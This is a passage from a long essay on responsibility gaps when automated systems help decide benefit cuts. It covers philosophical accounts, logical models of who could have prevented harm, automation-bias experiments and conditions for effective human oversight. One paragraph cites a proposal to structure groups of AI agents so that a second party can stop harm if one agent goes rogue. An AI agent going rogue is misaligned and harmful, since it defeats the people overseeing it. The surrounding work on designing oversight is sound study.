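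Other critics will say that what was missing was blame, not answerability. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, and he challenges his opponents to explain why anyone needs more once a fair system of answering is in place. If the answers reveal fault, blame can follow. This relies heavily on explanations, which would not rehouse a claimant who has lost her home. But finding a guilty party would not by itself give her the money and housing she needs either.

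### Stepping forward afterwards

Several philosophers accept that gaps exist and propose ways to fill them. Pettit would hold the organisation itself responsible, and he thinks nothing else can guard against gaps. Christian List, who has written with Pettit on group agents, extends the idea to AI. He thinks an AI system could fill the gap as a company does if it met the conditions for responsibility. If it didn't, someone else should accept strict liability for its harms as a second-best solution.

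The benefits agency is a more promising candidate for responsibility than its software because the agency can explain itself, pay compensation and change its procedures. But it can't feel pain, so Pettit's proposal won't satisfy anyone who wants the responsible party to suffer.

Kiener raised a problem in 2022 for those who expect a commander or chief executive to fill a responsibility gap because of their post. If the chief executive already deserves blame, there was never a gap to fill. If she does not, she cannot take the blame on, because volunteering for guilt does not make anyone guilty. *Responsibility Gaps* suggests that other proposals may face similar trouble, and Pettit's does, because if the agency was at fault as an organisation, then someone was responsible all along. Pettit can accept this, since it means only that he has shown the gap to be an illusion, which is a good result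 for the claimant.

Under List's second-best solution, a firm accepts liability and the claimant gets paid. But the firm may have done nothing blameworthy, in which case any gap in moral responsibility remains.

David Enoch had taken a different approach in 2012, arguing that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will, and that Williams's lorry driver, who is not responsible at the moment of the accident, ought to do so. Kiener applied the idea to autonomous weapons. Enoch avoids the dilemma because he accepts that nobody can choose to be blameworthy. Presumably, a person can still take on the other things a responsible party owes, such as an explanation and an apology.

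Kiener now has an answer to the worry that people cannot create responsibility just by announcing it. Those who step forward were answerable from the start, and by stepping forward they permit others to question them in particular without treating them unjustly. If a director at the agency told the claimant to bring all her questions to him, she would no longer need to work out which engineer wrote which rule. If he had joined only last month, his apology might sound hollow because he played no part in the decision, but he could still open the files and restart her payments.

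Goetze argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Goetze calls this moral entanglement. This view also leaves a gap in blame, but the claimant does not have to depend on someone volunteering to take responsibility. It is less clear how far a single programmer could fulfil this duty when the employer controls the logs, the budget and the contract with the agency.

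Champagne and Ryan Tonkens would have a person accept blame before the machine does anything. This can avoid the dilemma because the promise creates an obligation that the person can break before any harm occurs. A manager who agrees to answer for the payroll check, and then lets the system go live without one, has already done something wrong when the harm occurs. Signing a form would not by itself make her guilty of what happens later.

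### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap when even the right decision does harm that seems to call for an answer. Suppose a housing officer has one empty flat and two equally desperate families. She could make the choice and live with it, persuade herself that nothing tragic has happened, or leave it to a machine, which feels no anguish. Danaher sees a place for all three responses. He thinks handing over the choice is sometimes best, even if nobody can then be responsible for the result, because it relieves people of a burden and may get them to do what someone has to do anyway.

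The housing officer is about as favourable an example as one could find, and even here the relief may be partly an illusion. Whoever defined desperate need for the machine had already made much of the tragic choice, out of the families' sight. The family without a flat suffers the same loss and has nobody to hear its side. *Responsibility Gaps* allows that a gap may do little harm in itself, but adds that a gap demands some response when it leaves many people without compensation for severe harm.

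The claimant's case isn't tragic in Danaher's sense, because nobody had to choose between her rent and another family's, and checking the right payroll record would have prevented the harm to her. An agency that described its false matches as hard choices would be misusing his argument.

### What the positions ask of each party

None of these philosophers wrote about the invented benefits agency. Applied to it, their views come out roughly as follows.

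| Position | Caseworker | Agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Königs, Demirtas | To blame only if he neglected something he had time to check | To blame only if it was careless, for instance by dropping a check | To blame only if it tested or sold the rule carelessly |
| Tigard | Can give his reasons, thin as they are | Can owe reasons even if it deserves no blame | Can owe reasons for how the rule works |
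| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | Needs the time and information to reject a bad flag | Must keep the risk of the whole procedure acceptable | Must keep the risk from the rule acceptable |
| Kiener | Answerable, though a short answer may do | Answerable, and a sensible first party to ask | Answerable even if its testing was faultless |
| Pettit | May have done nothing wrong | Can be responsible as an organisation | Can be responsible as an organisation |
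| Enoch, Goetze | Could offer an explanation, but controls little else | Someone in charge should step forward | Its designers should take responsibility for the system |
| Danaher | A machine may relieve him of a truly tragic choice | May hand over tragic choices, but not avoidable errors | Could supply a system for tragic choices only |

When all three parties were careless, the disagreement about gaps hardly matters. Königs would blame them, Kiener would ask them to answer for what happened and then allow blame, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would add that the system should not have been running in that condition. None of these positions gives the agency a reason to stop its inquiry at the caseworker just because he clicked last.

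Kiener and Königs do disagree about the freak mix-up, mainly over the vendor. The agency owes the claimant an explanation because it is a public body, but a private firm has no such general duty. On Kiener's view, she may still ask the vendor to account for its part, however careful it was. On Königs's view, a vendor that took proper care has done nothing blameworthy and might reasonably leave the explanation to the agency. But the claimant can't just take the vendor's word that it was careful. To satisfy either philosopher, the vendor would need to have kept its test results and the version of the rule that flagged her, and to produce them.

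## What happens to responsibility when several parties must act?

Kiener and Königs disagree about what a careful vendor owes the claimant. A group of logicians has studied the narrower question of who could have prevented the harm, given what each party could do and in what order. The answer depends only on how the decision is set up, so an agency can work it out before it buys software.

### The power to prevent an outcome

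The logicians start from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov read this strictly, which is why their test asks for an action that would have worked whatever the others did. They call responsibility in this sense counterfactual. When the parties take turns and each can see the earlier moves, the test holds those moves fixed and considers every possible later one. Write γ for "no harm occurs" and vᵢ for the choices of party i, where n parties act in order. Party i had the power to prevent the harm if

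∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Party i is responsible for a harm that happens if it had a choice that would have avoided the harm whatever the later parties chose.

The table below sets out the earlier example of the two factories on a river.

| | B pollutes | B does not pollute |
|---|---|---|
| **A pollutes** | Fish die | Fish live |
| **A does not pollute** | Fish live | Fish live |

If both factories pollute, responsibility is diffused even when they take turns, because each could still have saved the fish on its own. For the same reason, any diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once remains whatever order they act in.

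In many US states, clemency spares a prisoner on death row only if a clemency board and the governor both support it.

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Board refuses** | Executed | Executed |
| **Board supports** | Executed | Spared |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse at the same moment, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. In practice the board decides first. If it supports the prisoner and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible, because by then he could have saved him. But if the board refuses, the gap remains, because the board could not have been sure the governor would agree, and the governor had no power to overrule the board. If the governor decides first, the roles are reversed.

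In the third example, the order matters a great deal. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and are disqualified.

| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
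| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | One responsible person |

When Ann chooses first, Bob can copy her, and if he doesn't, Charles still can. When she chooses last, the men can't guarantee a match, but she can always copy one of them.

### Three ways to arrange the benefits decision

The claimant's case can take any of these forms, depending on how the vendor and the agency divide the work.

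| Arrangement | What goes wrong | Who could have guaranteed otherwise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and agency can each veto a cut | Neither vetoes a wrongful one | Both | Diffusion |
| The vendor must patch a faulty rule and the agency must install the patch | The vendor does nothing | Neither | Gap |
| The caseworker decides last, and nobody before him can rule out a cut | He approves a wrongful one | The caseworker | One responsible party |

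The caseworker is solely responsible less often than it seems, even if he can always stop a cut. If payments can stop only after the vendor's system flags a claimant, the vendor could have protected her by not flagging her, so it is responsible too. For the caseworker to be solely responsible, he would need the power to cut off people the system had never flagged, and his managers would have to give up their power to stop him. An agency that wants one person to be responsible for each decision may not accept those conditions.

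The gap in the second arrangement is hard to accept. The vendor did nothing about a faulty rule, and its excuse is that the agency might not have installed a patch anyway. Most people would still hold the vendor responsible, which suggests that the test leaves something out.

### Guaranteeing the harm

Jiang and Naumov mention a different test, under which a party is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if its action guaranteed that outcome. When the board and the governor refuse clemency at the same moment, each refusal guarantees the execution, so both are responsible.

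*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) adapts this test to parties who take turns. Its example is the case of Barry Beach. A Montana court sentenced him in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder, and his lawyer petitioned for clemency in 2014. On Shi's definition, a party sees to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that removed the last chance of any other outcome. If the board refuses first, only the board is responsible for leaving Beach in prison. The governor might also have refused, but he never got to choose, and Shi argues that blaming him for what he planned would punish a thoughtcrime.

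By this test, the vendor that writes no patch is solely responsible for the uncorrected rule, which is much closer to ordinary judgment. But the test does worse with the two vetoes, because the vendor and the agency could each have vetoed a wrongful cut. Neither could have guaranteed the cut alone, so neither saw to it. Each test therefore covers a case in which nobody is responsible under the other. Shi shows that in some processes nobody is responsible under either test.

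Shi's remedy is to ask who could have prevented the gap. Had the vendor written the patch, the agency would have either installed it or been responsible for not doing so. Neither case leaves a gap, so the vendor is responsible for the gap, though not for the error. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) restates Shi's theorem that in a process with N possible endings, repeating the question up to order N − 1 always closes the gap. The patch case has three endings, so the second order is enough. In a long process, the person identified could be responsible only for a gap in responsibility for an earlier gap, which would be hard to use in a legal claim.

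The agency could instead change who controls what. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three factories around three lakes. Each factory in turn must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and two loads in one lake kill the fish. If three different owners run the factories, the first two can leave the third with no safe lake, and nobody is responsible. If one company owns the second and third factories, it can always respond safely to the first, so the gap disappears. Merging the first and second factories doesn't help, because their owner still cannot control what the third does.

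A contract could allow the vendor to install its own patches for the faulty rule, or give the agency a switch that turns the rule off. Either way, one party could prevent the next false match on its own and would be responsible if it happened.

### Why the theorems favour a single decision-maker

Several theorems show how hard it is to share a decision and still have clear responsibility for it. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, consider three properties that a decision procedure might have:

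1. It has no dictator, meaning nobody who can force any outcome they like.
2. It has no voids, meaning that someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
3. It has no fragmentation, meaning that everyone who is responsible for some feature is responsible for the same features.

They prove that no procedure in the large class they study can have all three.

Fragmentation is easiest to see in the example of a hiring committee. The vote is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben is a man who works on social choice theory, Alice is a woman in the same field, and Charlie is a man who works on econometrics. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

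Braham and van Hees use a looser test than Jiang and Naumov. A person is responsible if they causally contributed to the outcome and could have chosen something less likely to contribute to it. They needn't have been able to prevent it for certain, so the vendor that writes no patch is responsible. Gaps are rarer under this test but still occur. For example, if two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and guess differently between two equally likely ones, neither is responsible for their missing each other. Braham and van Hees don't see a gap in Pettit's committee, because they think its members could reasonably have voted strategically.

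They would give up the third property and accept fragmentation as the least bad option, because dictators concentrate power and voids let culpable managers escape responsibility. In the benefits case, the vendor might answer for the false match and the agency for stopping the money without notice. That seems fair, but someone must then decide how much of the lost rent each owes, and both have a reason to dispute their share.

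Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply the stricter test to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves. They prove that such a process is free of gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one party can bring about either answer alone. It need not be the same party each time. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a matter or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. Only the dean is ever individually responsible, and she always is, because she could have decided the matter either way. A benefits manager who could settle any case but sends the awkward ones to a panel would be in the same position.

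The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because it requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, including the good ones. Naumov and Tao's example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires the President to give the order and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If the country is under attack and no missiles are launched, nobody is responsible, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. Similarly, when the vendor and the agency can each veto a cut, both are responsible for every wrongful cut, but perhaps nobody is responsible when a fraudster keeps getting paid. An agency that cares mainly about wrongful cuts can accept that gap without putting anyone in sole charge. The theorem no longer holds when there is a third possible answer,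 such as "maybe".

In their paper on diffusion, Naumov and Tao prove that a process in which parties take turns can avoid diffusion only if it too is an elected dictatorship. With just two parties, one of them must have complete control from the start. But complete control does not always prevent diffusion, as the presidential veto shows. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have saved it. Yet Congress, which the model treats as a single agent, could have forced the bill to pass or fail from the start. So an agency that keeps the final say over its vendor is not necessarily the only responsible party.

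### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests have a yes-or-no result. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, instead defines a degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the party in question. A party that did not help cause the outcome has a degree of zero.

If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter's switch could decide the election. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The six voters' degrees add up to six, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability either.

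When the vendor and the agency both fail to veto a wrongful cut, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vendor wrote no patch and the agency would not have installed one, either party would have been decisive only after one change by the other, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the agency was ready to install the patch, the vendor has a degree of 1 and the agency 0. This seems a much better answer than a gap, but it depends on what the agency would have done with a patch it never received, and there may be no record of that.

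Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. If so, agencies should be careful about replacing one approver with a large panel. A single person who approves a wrongful cut has a degree of responsibility of 1. If eleven people approve it unanimously under majority rule, each has a degree of 1/6, though the claimant loses the same amount.

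### Knowledge and duty

Naumov and Tao use an example about drawing straws to show why responsibility should depend on knowledge. Officials in Northumberland, England, settled a tied council election this way in 2017. In the example, Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without being able to tell them apart. The other straw would have changed the result, so under the basic test he is responsible for his bad luck. Naumov and Tao therefore add, roughly, that a responsible party must also have known which action would change the result.

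Whether the caseworker passes this stricter test depends on how we describe the outcome. He knows that clicking "dismiss" would prevent a cut, so he is responsible for the cut. But his job is to pay eligible people and stop paying ineligible ones, and he doesn't know which button would avoid a mistake. He is as ignorant as Bob, so he is not responsible for deciding wrongly.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the caseworker believes that one flag in a hundred is false, his degree of blame for wrongly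 cutting someone off is 1/100 each time he approves a flag. If the vendor had told him that half the flags on common names were false, his degree of blame would be 1/2 each time he approved one of those. Keeping him ignorant therefore lowers his blame without helping the claimant. Chockler and Halpern suggest that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know.

The model also leaves out duty, which is a more serious omission. Jiang and Naumov tell the story of an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. Although the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on, so he alone is counterfactually responsible. Most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely, but the model covers only what happens once the light changes.

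An investigator faces the same choice about where to begin. If the model starts when the flag appears on the screen, it contains only the caseworker. If it starts with the purchase of the system, it also includes the vendor's testing and the agency's decision to give no notice. The choice of parties matters just as much. If someone added a power company that could have blacked out the agency's office, the model would count it as responsible. An investigator would leave it out because it has no duty to check benefit claims, but the formula doesn't include that reason. Someone has to establish who had which duties before the logic is much use.

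### Checking a large approval process

A table like the ones above is enough to find the gaps in a chain of two or three parties. But a large hospital or bank may have dozens of approvals, with rules about who can override whom, and even thirty yes-or-no approvals can combine in more than a billion ways.

Jiang and Naumov show that there is likely no shortcut for checking that a process is free of diffusion. They consider processes in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, and a compact formula describes which combinations of actions do harm. For these processes, the check is a Π₂-complete problem, which has the form "for every … there is …". For every harmful combination and every pair of parties, at least one of the two must have had no safe action, meaning that for every action it could have taken, there is some later response that leads to harm.

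Checking for gaps is one level harder: it is Π₃-complete. To rule out gaps, every harmful combination must include a party that had an action that was safe whatever the later responses. A complete problem is as hard as any at its level, so no method can solve all cases quickly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Surprisingly, checking for both faults at once is only Π₂-complete, and so easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone.

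These results concern the worst case, and many real processes are simple enough to check. Jiang and Naumov also cite Shi's finding that the check for gaps is quick if someone has already written out every possible sequence of moves, although that list may be enormous. So an organisation with a complicated process can't count on buying a tool to certify it afterwards. It would do better to design the process so that anyone can see who can stop each kind of harm.

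Mohsen and Naumov's method can help with the design. Given a process drawn as a diagram of steps, it quickly determines whether control of the steps could be reassigned so that at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome. If so, it produces such an assignment, which they prove never needs more than k parties. They call this property peer k-oversight and recommend it for groups of AI agents, because with two responsible parties, one can still prevent the harm if the other makes a mistake or goes rogue.

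Jiang and Naumov would call the same arrangement diffusion and count it as a fault. The mathematics can't show which description is better. If the vendor and the agency can each veto a wrongful cut to the claimant's payments, she has two chances of keeping them, as long as neither skips the check because the other is supposed to do it.

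## Do people check less carefully when someone else is also checking?

Whether two parties who each hold a veto will both actually check is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, first in emergencies and later among people who monitor machines.

### Bystanders

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had witnessed the attack without intervening. Later researchers questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané to test whether the number of witnesses could itself explain why nobody helps (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

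Experimenters put students at New York University in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. Each student heard one, two or five other voices, all recorded. One voice belonged to a young man who said he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to come out and report the seizure.

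| Other listeners the student believed were there | Students who reported before the cut-off | Time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from a footnote in Darley and Latané. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, at least one of them helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. A student who believed there were four other listeners was much less likely to act, but five people could have acted, and by the end of the seizure these two effects almost exactly cancel out. After 45 seconds, however, the victim's chance of help was about 50 per cent with a single listener and zero with five. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students, so the percentages are rough.

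Darley and Latané suggest that witnesses share both the responsibility for helping and the blame for not helping, and that someone who can't see the others may assume one of them is already helping. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, which suggests that people are poor judges of this effect in themselves.

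Real emergencies often turn out better. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 90.9 per cent of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of this by about 1.1. This is compatible with the older result because most individuals still did nothing. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The study counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, which would include their friends.

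A decision chain lacks several things that probably helped those victims. People in a street can see one another and see that something is wrong, but the caseworker can't see whether the vendor tested its matching rule, and a false flag looks just like a true one. A chain also has two or three checkers rather than sixteen.

### Checking beside a machine

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and it affects dull monitoring tasks as well as physical ones. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Harkins and Szymanski published in 1989. People watched a computer screen for brief flashes, and they made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

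People can also check less carefully when the other checker is a machine. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's prompts instead of looking for information oneself. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) links it to a general human preference for whatever takes the least mental effort. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The caseworker who approved "undeclared earnings" made a commission error.

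Skitka tested how much the machine itself contributes. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, which meant keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over a session of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 per cent, which is also the rate that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported. Students without an aid missed only 3 per cent of the same events. (Skitka's discussion implies 35 per cent for the aided group, but that does not fit the average.)

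The students had not simply trusted the aid too much. The experimenters had warned them that it could fail, and the students underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They also reported trying as hard as the students without an aid. But those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had done badly may have been looking for an excuse.

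Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An agency could therefore find that its software improves average accuracy without noticing that caseworkers have become worse at catching the software's mistakes, which is the main reason for having caseworkers.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they had gauges and a map in front of them throughout that they knew were always right. The caseworker has nothing comparable on his screen, so in this respect the students' task was easier than his.

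### Adding a colleague

Skitka's next study tested whether adding a second person helps catch what one person and the machine both miss. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same sort of aid. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

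The second person made no significant difference. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (about 31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (about 54 per cent). Two people who each missed 31 per cent of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, but the pairs evidently missed far more than that.

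It isn't clear that loafing was the reason. The co-pilots had sums to do, and some events may have been hard for anyone to notice. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which automation bias also persisted among two-person crews of real pilots, but that study had no lone pilots for comparison.

Skitka also varied the training. Some participants were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Only the lesson about errors helped. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A benefits agency should therefore not expect much from adding a reminder to check each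 flag.

### Being accountable and feeling responsible

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether professional pilots in simulated flights would check more carefully if they expected to have to justify their work. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found differences only afterwards, when they compared pilots who said they felt accountable with those who did not. That comparison can't show that feeling accountable changed anyone's behaviour, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

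*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students who had been made accountable.

The two groups may have differed because the pilots had already learned from airline work to expect questions about their decisions, so the experiment added little, while the students started with nothing at stake. A caseworker could resemble either group. If his managers only ask how many flags he cleared, he is accountable for his speed, and neither experiment gives any reason to think that this would make him check more carefully.

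More recently, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. For some participants, the software greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. It never removed the right answer in the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash. Everyone then rated how responsible they felt.

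Participants who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than the rest. They also felt they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Whether the others had two, four or six options made no difference. Every group held the developer about equally responsible, so participants with only one option did not shift responsibility to the developer.

These ratings measure a feeling, and the experiment does not show that those participants tried less hard. The feeling may also have been accurate, because someone with one button has little control. Participants could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, since rejecting every action could not save the drone.

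The caseworker also has one proposal to accept or reject, but his "dismiss" button works, even if he can't tell when to use it. The experiment suggests that an agency could preserve his sense of responsibility by giving him a second real option, such as holding the case until someone has phoned the claimant. He might not check more carefully as a result, though. The drone supervisors' decisions were more accurate only when the software left them a single action, which was the right one.

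### How far the results carry over

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, doing an unfamiliar task for about an hour, and their mistakes did not cause anyone to lose rent. Caseworkers do the same job for years, which could change the results in either direction. They may learn which kinds of flag are usually wrong, and they may worry about a complaint or dismissal. But they may also get bored, and they have less reason to open a file if the last few hundred flags all seemed fine.

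The experiments also differ from his job in the timing of the checks. Skitka's pairs watched one screen at the same time. In a decision chain, people usually check one after another, and the second reviewer may see that a colleague has already approved the case. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it seems likely to weaken the second check further, since the reviewer no longer has to guess whether someone else has looked.

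So the percentages shouldn't be applied to a benefits office. It is easier to believe the more general finding that a second checker adds less than we would expect if the checks were independent. Some of the shortfall doesn't depend on psychology, because two careful people will make the same mistake if they have the same misleading information.

### What a second reviewer is worth

A calculation with invented miss rates shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agency's software produces 1,000 false flags in a year. In 100 of them, nothing on the screen or in the file looks wrong, as when two women share a name and a date of birth, so no reviewer catches them. A reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of the other 900, or 180, so 280 families wrongly lose their payments.

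The agency now adds a second reviewer, and either of them can stop a cut, which the logicians would count as diffusion.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrongful cuts per 1,000 false flags |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 280 |
| Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated | 78 |
| Two reviewers who both miss the same 100 undetectable flags | 136 |
| The same two, each now missing 30% of the other flags | 181 |
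| The same two, each now missing 45% of the other flags | 282 |

A manager who multiplies 28 per cent by 28 per cent will expect the second reviewer to prevent 202 wrongful cuts. Including the undetectable flags reduces that number to 144. If each reviewer also checks a little less carefully because of the other, it falls to 99, about half of what the manager expected. If they both check much less carefully, the results are slightly worse than with one reviewer, even though the agency is paying a second salary.

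For the detectable flags, if a lone reviewer misses a proportion m and each member of a pair misses a proportion p, the pair does better only if p² is less than m. If m is 20 per cent, p has to stay below about 45 per cent. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment came very close to break-even. Alone, 15 per cent of them failed to report the seizure in time. With one other listener, 38 per cent failed, and the square of that is just over 14 per cent.

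Relaxing by that much may be unusual, and a second reviewer will often be worth having. But two reviewers can't catch the 100 undetectable flags, however hard they work. The claimant's flag was one of those, so a third or fourth colleague looking at the same screen would have approved it too.

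## Who answers for the friction that makes a human check real?

Adding reviewers does little good if none of them can refuse a flag. To reject a bad one, the caseworker needs time to look into it, information that could show it to be wrong, and the competence to understand that information. He also needs the authority to say no and some assurance that his managers won't punish him for it. He may already have the competence, but the rest depends on the agency and the vendor.

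Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more formal list. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

1. Causal power: they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the system, the case and the effects of stepping in.
3. Self-control: they can act on their own judgment and keep their attention on the task.
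4. Fitting intentions: their aims suit the role.

The definition requires all four conditions, although how much power or knowledge a person needs varies with the context. The caseworker has causal power, since his "dismiss" button works. He has almost no epistemic access, because he sees only one line of text. His self-control probably weakens over a hundred flags. He may well want to pay the right people, but that aim is harder to keep to if his manager only counts how many flags he clears.

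An employer can take away these conditions without changing anyone's job title. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Poland's job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had this causal power only on paper. They had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

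The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system that wasn't, and some saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So a reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a bad decision if he thinks his employer wants it. The EDPS therefore adds agency to its own version of the four conditions, citing Green's 2022 work on human oversight. It argues that operators have agency only if they can override the system without fearing the consequences.

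A system's design also limits what a reviewer can contribute. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify designs using an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program runs by itself but sometimes stops to query an outside source. Here that source is a person. A query counts as real only if the answer can change the result in some way other than halting the program. In "trivial monitoring" the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it continue or stop it. In "endpoint action" it makes exactly one, at the end, and the answer becomes the result. In "involved interaction" it makes more than one and does further work in between.

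Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a conversation about the trip from the start. The caseworker, like the driver offered one route, can only accept or reject. They think this design is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to halt the process, though they still consider the power to stop a machine crucial for safety. They also acknowledge that a firm could disguise a trivial design by asking people pointless questions.

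### When cases arrive faster than anyone can check them

Time is the easiest of these needs to quantify. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar write G for the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and H for the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Suppose the caseworker needs six minutes to check a flag properly, including the payroll record and the claim file. H is then 80 flags per eight-hour day.

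| Flags per day (G) | G/H | Time for each flag | Share he could check properly if he only glanced at the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 80% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 40% |
| 600 | 7.5 | 48 seconds | 13% |

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the reviewer no longer has the minimum time needed to understand a decision. He then approves on the strength of a substitute, such as a high score or a green tick. They call this ritual review, because the signature survives but the understanding behind it does not. The result is a responsibility vacuum, which they define for a decision D and any person or body E as

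Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, the decision happened, and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

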